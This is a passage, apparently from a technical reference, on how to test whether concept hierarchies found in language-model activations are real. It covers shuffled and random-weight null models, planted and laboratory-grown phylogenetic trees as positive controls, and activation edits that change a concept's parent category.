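The control with random parents answers the simplest form of the objection. If the child and parent vectors are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, child minus parent has a cosine similarity of −1/√2, or about −0.71, with the parent, because it contains the whole parent vector with a minus sign. High dimension alone therefore predicts a value far from zero, and Park and colleagues found such values with random parents.

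The shuffled baseline assigns the word vectors to words at random but keeps the categories, so every mammal is still an animal. The cosines stayed near zero, and Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix. Suppose a parent has *N* words whose vectors are perpendicular and have squared length *d*. The average of any subset has a dot product of *d*/*N* with the average of all *N*, which is also the squared length of the parent's average. Subtracting the parent's average from the subset's average therefore leaves a vector perpendicular to the parent's average, as it did for the bleggs. So nested word lists are enough to produce the right angle, whatever the words mean.

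To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70% of its words. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones did not. Park and colleagues mention a cosine of −0.2, which is about nine times the chance level of 0.022 in magnitude.

A calculation made for this reference shows where that number comes from. With separate samples, the dot product of the two averages is still *d*/*N* on average, but the parent's squared length rises to *d*/(0.7*N*). The cosine becomes negative by an amount that depends on the child's share of its parent's words:

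| Child's share of the parent's words | Shuffled vectors, all words | Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.24 |
| 90% | 0 | −0.36 |

The real vectors avoid this shift if the words in each category share a common direction, because averaging 70% of them then gives almost the same result as averaging all of them. The split test therefore shows that real categories are coherent. This rules out the objection that any nested lists would pass the test, but it doesn't show that the levels above those categories are real.

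Suppose birds share one vector and tools share another, perpendicular and equally long. A made-up parent that is half birds and half tools has the vector (bird + tool)/2, and the bird vector minus the parent is (bird − tool)/2. The dot product of these two is (1 − 1)/4 = 0, so this meaningless parent would pass even with separate 70% samples, provided the groups were large enough to average out the noise. Shuffling all the words can't reveal the problem, because it destroys the coherent groups as well as the hierarchy above them.

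Siblings are a better test because, under the theory, their similarity should be clearly above zero. The vectors for mammal and bird should both contain the animal vector, whereas those for bird and tool in the example are perpendicular. Park and colleagues found that the similarities between category vectors followed distance in WordNet. In the shuffled data, siblings were nearly perpendicular, although parents and children still resembled each other because they shared words. This result for siblings is stronger evidence for the hierarchy than the right angles are.

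In the emotion example, Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but if both are kinds of emotion, they should share a component. Park argued that their plot hadn't used an estimated vector for joy, and calculated a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness from their word lists. The cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness − joy" was 0.68, far from a right angle. Emotions are a poor negative control anyway because, unlike the nonsense categories and the random matrix, they may form a real hierarchy.

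None of these baselines tests whether the model uses the geometry. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors built only from word co-occurrence.

### Null models for an extracted tree

The same reasoning applies to any extracted tree. A null model generates data that lack one specific property, and the researcher runs the whole extraction method on them. Different null models catch different false claims:

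| Null model | What it keeps | False claim it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the leaf names on the finished tree | The tree's shape | The tree matches WordNet better than chance |
| Shuffle each feature's activations across inputs | How often each feature fires | A parent covers its child because they are related |
| Give coherent groups random parents | The groups themselves | There is structure above the groups |
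| Use a model with random weights | Architecture, inputs and extraction method | The model learned the hierarchy |
| Simulate data on a star tree | Outer branch lengths and sample size | The leaves form groups |
| Simulate data on the fitted tree | The inferred groups and sampling noise | A tree is an adequate description |

If the control shuffles words across the whole vocabulary, "invoice" can end up among the birds, and almost any vectors that reflect topic will outperform it. Shuffling words only within each tree keeps the topic fixed, so vectors can outperform that control only if they place the words in roughly the right positions.

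In *HiPACE*, Jinyuan Zhang used random siblings as a null model for the test of collapsed concepts. Zhang measured the gap between parent and child vectors in SAEs for Pythia-160M, using families of words from WordNet. Zhang chose a statistic on one set of families, then tested it unchanged on others. On the first set, the statistic's partial correlation with the order the theory predicts was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. On the unseen families, the correlations were −0.605 and −0.914, more extreme than in any of 500 draws with random siblings.

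Zhang reports *p* = 0.002 for this, the lowest value that 500 draws allow. The usual formula for a shuffling test is

*p* = (number of draws at least as extreme + 1) ÷ (number of draws + 1)

which gives 1/501 here. A researcher who wanted to test thousands of links with a Bonferroni correction would need far more draws, or a formula for the tail of the distribution.

A network with random weights is a useful control because part of any hierarchy may come from the inputs. Two photographs of owls have similar pixels, so even an untrained network may give them similar activations. If its tree also separates owls from cars, learning can't explain all of the trained model's tree. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a control of this kind, a GPT-2 with random weights.

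A star tree shows how much grouping to expect from noise. Suppose four concepts form a star in which every pair has a true correlation of 0.25, and we estimate the correlations from 2,048 independent, normally distributed samples. When we convert the estimates to distances by taking logarithms, one of the three distance sums will be the smallest by chance. An approximate calculation gives an estimated inner branch of 0.06 on average, although the true length is zero. In about 10% of such datasets, the estimate will be at least 0.105, the length of the real inner branch in the kakapo example. A branch of that length would therefore be weak evidence of a group at these correlations.

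A parametric bootstrap simulates new data from the fitted tree and its branch lengths, whereas the ordinary bootstrap resamples the original data. Suppose a hierarchy has a mean delta score of 0.35, which could reflect noise or a real conflict. If datasets simulated on the fitted tree score between 0.18 and 0.24, the assumed noise is too small to explain the observed score, so either the concepts don't fit one tree or the noise model is wrong. If the simulated datasets score between 0.30 and 0.40, the observed score gives no reason to reject the tree.

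The simulations that check for long-branch attraction use the same method on a tree that lacks the suspect branch. They can detect the error only if they include its cause. For example, a simulation in which all features are equally common wouldn't reproduce an error caused by pooling common and rare features.

### Trees that researchers grew or planted

A method that never reports a hierarchy would pass every negative control, so validation also needs positive controls. Biologists rarely know the true tree of living species, but they can produce lineages with a known tree in the lab. In 1992, David Hillis and colleagues grew bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations. They split the population repeatedly and recorded each split, then tried to reconstruct the history from maps of the final viruses' DNA.

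All five methods tested recovered the correct branching order out of the 135,135 possible for nine lineages, but they differed in their estimates of branch lengths. One method also inferred the ancestors' DNA maps with more than 98% accuracy. According to a Macmillan biology textbook, such experiments have confirmed the accuracy of phylogenetic methods and helped refine them.

A control can't show which method is best if every method succeeds on it. The first T7 tree was balanced, which made it fairly easy. Sousa and colleagues (2008) later grew an asymmetrical one. Useful controls for concept hierarchies would likewise include lopsided trees, unequal branches and flat groups with a dozen children.

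A known hierarchy is much easier to plant in artificial data than to produce by growing viruses. In *SynthSAEBench*, the generator sets a child feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive, so the true parent is active whenever its child is. The generator can also make siblings mutually exclusive. If both rules apply throughout and each feature has a single parent, the features should pass the exact test for fitting on one tree. A researcher could then train an SAE on the data and count how many planted links the extraction method recovers.

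The optional scaling of a child's strength with its parent's works as follows:

new child strength = child strength × parent strength ÷ parent's average strength

If the parent's average is 1.5, a child with strength 2 rises to 4 when the parent fires at 3 and falls to 1 when the parent fires at 0.75. Running a method with and without this setting would show whether the method relies on parents and children varying together, which real concepts may not do.

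Using planted data, Shen and colleagues found that the feature forest often assigned the wrong parents, a failure that reconstruction scores would miss. Grandien and colleagues used ImageNet's classes for a separate task, checking the measures themselves. A perfect score on planted data is weak evidence about real models if the generator shares the method's assumptions. For example, a Tree SAE has an advantage if every planted child has one parent and complete coverage.

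### Known trees inside trained models

Some trained models process data that really came from a tree, with languages or species as its leaves instead of concepts. The question is whether researchers can recover the history of those languages or species from the model's activations.

*Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Rama and colleagues. They took concepts whose words tend to change slowly and ran the translations through a multilingual version of the language model BERT. For each pair of languages, they measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for each concept, then averaged over concepts. Clustering the languages by these averages gave groups that corresponded well to the language families established by experts. The variation in distance for individual concepts also correlated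 with existing rankings of how stable those concepts are.

Language families are a good positive control because experts have evidence for them that doesn't depend on BERT. But related languages often have similar spelling and the same script, which BERT receives directly. Clustering the languages by spelling alone would show how much the model adds.

Models of DNA offer a similar test. *GENERator* (2025) took random stretches of DNA from species in six broad groups of organisms with complex cells and plotted the model's vectors for them in two dimensions. The six groups formed separate clusters, and the separation improved when the model grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters or the input grew from 16,000 to 96,000 DNA letters. The stretches came from different places in each genome, so the model couldn't simply match copies of the same gene.

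Separate clusters confirm only one level of the tree. Six groups can branch in 105 ways before we choose a root, and all of them are compatible with six clean clusters. A two-dimensional plot can also distort the distances between clusters, so it is better to use the original vectors to test which groups belong together.

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that Evo 2, another DNA model, encodes evolutionary distances between species as distances along a curved surface in its activations. If so, a test that uses straight-line distances could miss a tree that is present. Suppose four species lie on a semicircle of radius 1, at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees. If distances are measured along the curve in steps of 60 degrees, the three sums are 2, 4 and 4, which satisfy the four-point condition exactly. With straight-line distances, the sums are 2, 3 and 3.46, and the delta score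 rises from 0 to 0.32.

A common way to estimate distances along a curved surface is to link each point to its nearest neighbours and add up the lengths on the shortest path. If there are so few links that the network contains no loops, the network is itself a tree and its path lengths are tree distances, so even random vectors would appear to fit a tree perfectly. Researchers who apply this method to concepts should therefore also run it on shuffled or untrained vectors, with the same number of neighbours, as a negative control.

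The comparison between DNA models and language models is also limited because species with recent common ancestors have similar DNA, so a simple count of short DNA sequences may already recover much of the tree. Success with Evo 2 suggests that a trained network can preserve a tree in a form that researchers can measure, but it does not show whether language models organise concepts in the same way.

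### Changing a parent concept

Interpretability researchers can change a model's activations while it runs. This is close to editing an ancestor and watching what happens to its descendants, which biologists can't do. If "bird" is a parent of "owl" in the model's computation, changing "bird" should affect what the model does with owls and robins but not salmon.

Park and colleagues made a limited test of this with Gemma's output vectors. They added a vector that pointed from one parent category to another, then measured the change in log odds between words from different categories:

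| Vector added | Change for the parent categories | Child categories compared | Change for the child categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 | mammal and reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | crystal and food | 0.38 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | athlete and player | −0.15 |

The averages fit the prediction well, but the results for individual word pairs varied. For mammals and reptiles, the standard deviation was 1.22, so a typical pair's odds would change by a factor of about 3, up or down. The plant-to-animal odds changed by a factor of about 170.

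This result is weaker evidence than it appears that the model uses the hierarchy. At the last step, the change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors, and is the same in every context. Park and colleagues could therefore calculate it without running the model. The test confirms the geometry of the output vectors but doesn't show that earlier layers compute with the hierarchy.

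In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues intervened in earlier layers. They used hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only cases that the model could answer correctly. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a child's activations to its parent's, based on how small changes in the child's activations affect the parent's. They inverted each map to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of France". They tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

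They then tried to change the parent. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the France direction from the activations for "Paris" at every layer and added the Germany direction. An edit succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Domain | Correct parent identified | Successful edits | Successful edits with directions from an ordinary linear classifier |
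|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% | 58% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% | 20% |
| People | 89% | 65% | 32% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% | 35% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% | 28% |

The edits made the model call the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, but failed to make it call LeBron James a tennis player. The success criterion is lenient, since the new parent only has to be more likely than the old one and could still be an unlikely answer.

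Researchers could not always change a parent that they found in the activations. On shared examples, they could identify an organism's correct parent 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B, but only 12% of edits succeeded. In Llama 3.2 3B, they could identify the parent 90% of the time, and 65% of edits succeeded.

The contrast was sharper between domains. A map trained on one domain often still identified parents in another, but edits worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The directions that affect the model's answers therefore seem largely specific to each domain. A researcher who validates a hierarchy of places by intervention can't assume that the result holds for animals.

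Sakata and colleagues also conclude that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes. By their measure, most distances between domains were 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a domain and ordinary nouns from text. But the concept directions had passed through the learned maps, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the activations, so some of the similarity may come from the maps. Maps trained with shuffled parents would be a fairer null model.

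Their edits change one link and check one answer. A test of the whole hierarchy would check its consequences as well:

| Edit | Should change | Should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Move Paris from France to Germany | Its country | Its continent; Osaka's country |
| Move Paris from France to Japan | Its country and continent | Osaka's country and continent |
| Weaken "bird" on bird inputs | Answers that depend on being a bird | The difference between owls and robins |
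| Weaken "bird" on fish inputs | Nothing | Answers about fish |

If changing Paris's country to Japan in the model left its continent as Europe, the model would probably be storing the two facts separately. No published study appears to have run this full set of checks on an extracted concept hierarchy.

The direction used for an edit affects whether other branches change too. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that moving tokens along one semantic direction also changes related features, in proportion to their cosine similarity. For example, if the bird and mammal vectors are each the animal vector plus their own refinement, and all three parts are perpendicular with length 1, then adding the full bird vector raises the dot product with bird by 2 and with mammal by 1. Adding only the refinement, bird − animal, raises the dot product with bird by 1 and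 leaves those with mammal and animal unchanged. An edit for birds that also changes mammals may therefore mean that the researcher used the wrong vector, even if the hierarchy is correct.

In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, switching off a parent also switches off its children because of the gate, so the effect has to be measured in the model's output. Absorption can hide a real parent-child relation, because if the owl feature already contains the bird direction, switching off the bird feature may change nothing on owl pictures.

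*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) recommends comparing a feature's effects across contexts, using the SAE's unedited reconstruction as the baseline so that reconstruction errors aren't counted as effects of the feature. A feature for Paris might have similar effects in a question about capitals and in a comparison of tourist destinations, but other features may play different roles in different contexts. A successful edit on one prompt is therefore weak evidence for a link. Repeating the edit on many prompts and comparing it with random directions of the same length would show whether the effect is consistent and specific to that parent.
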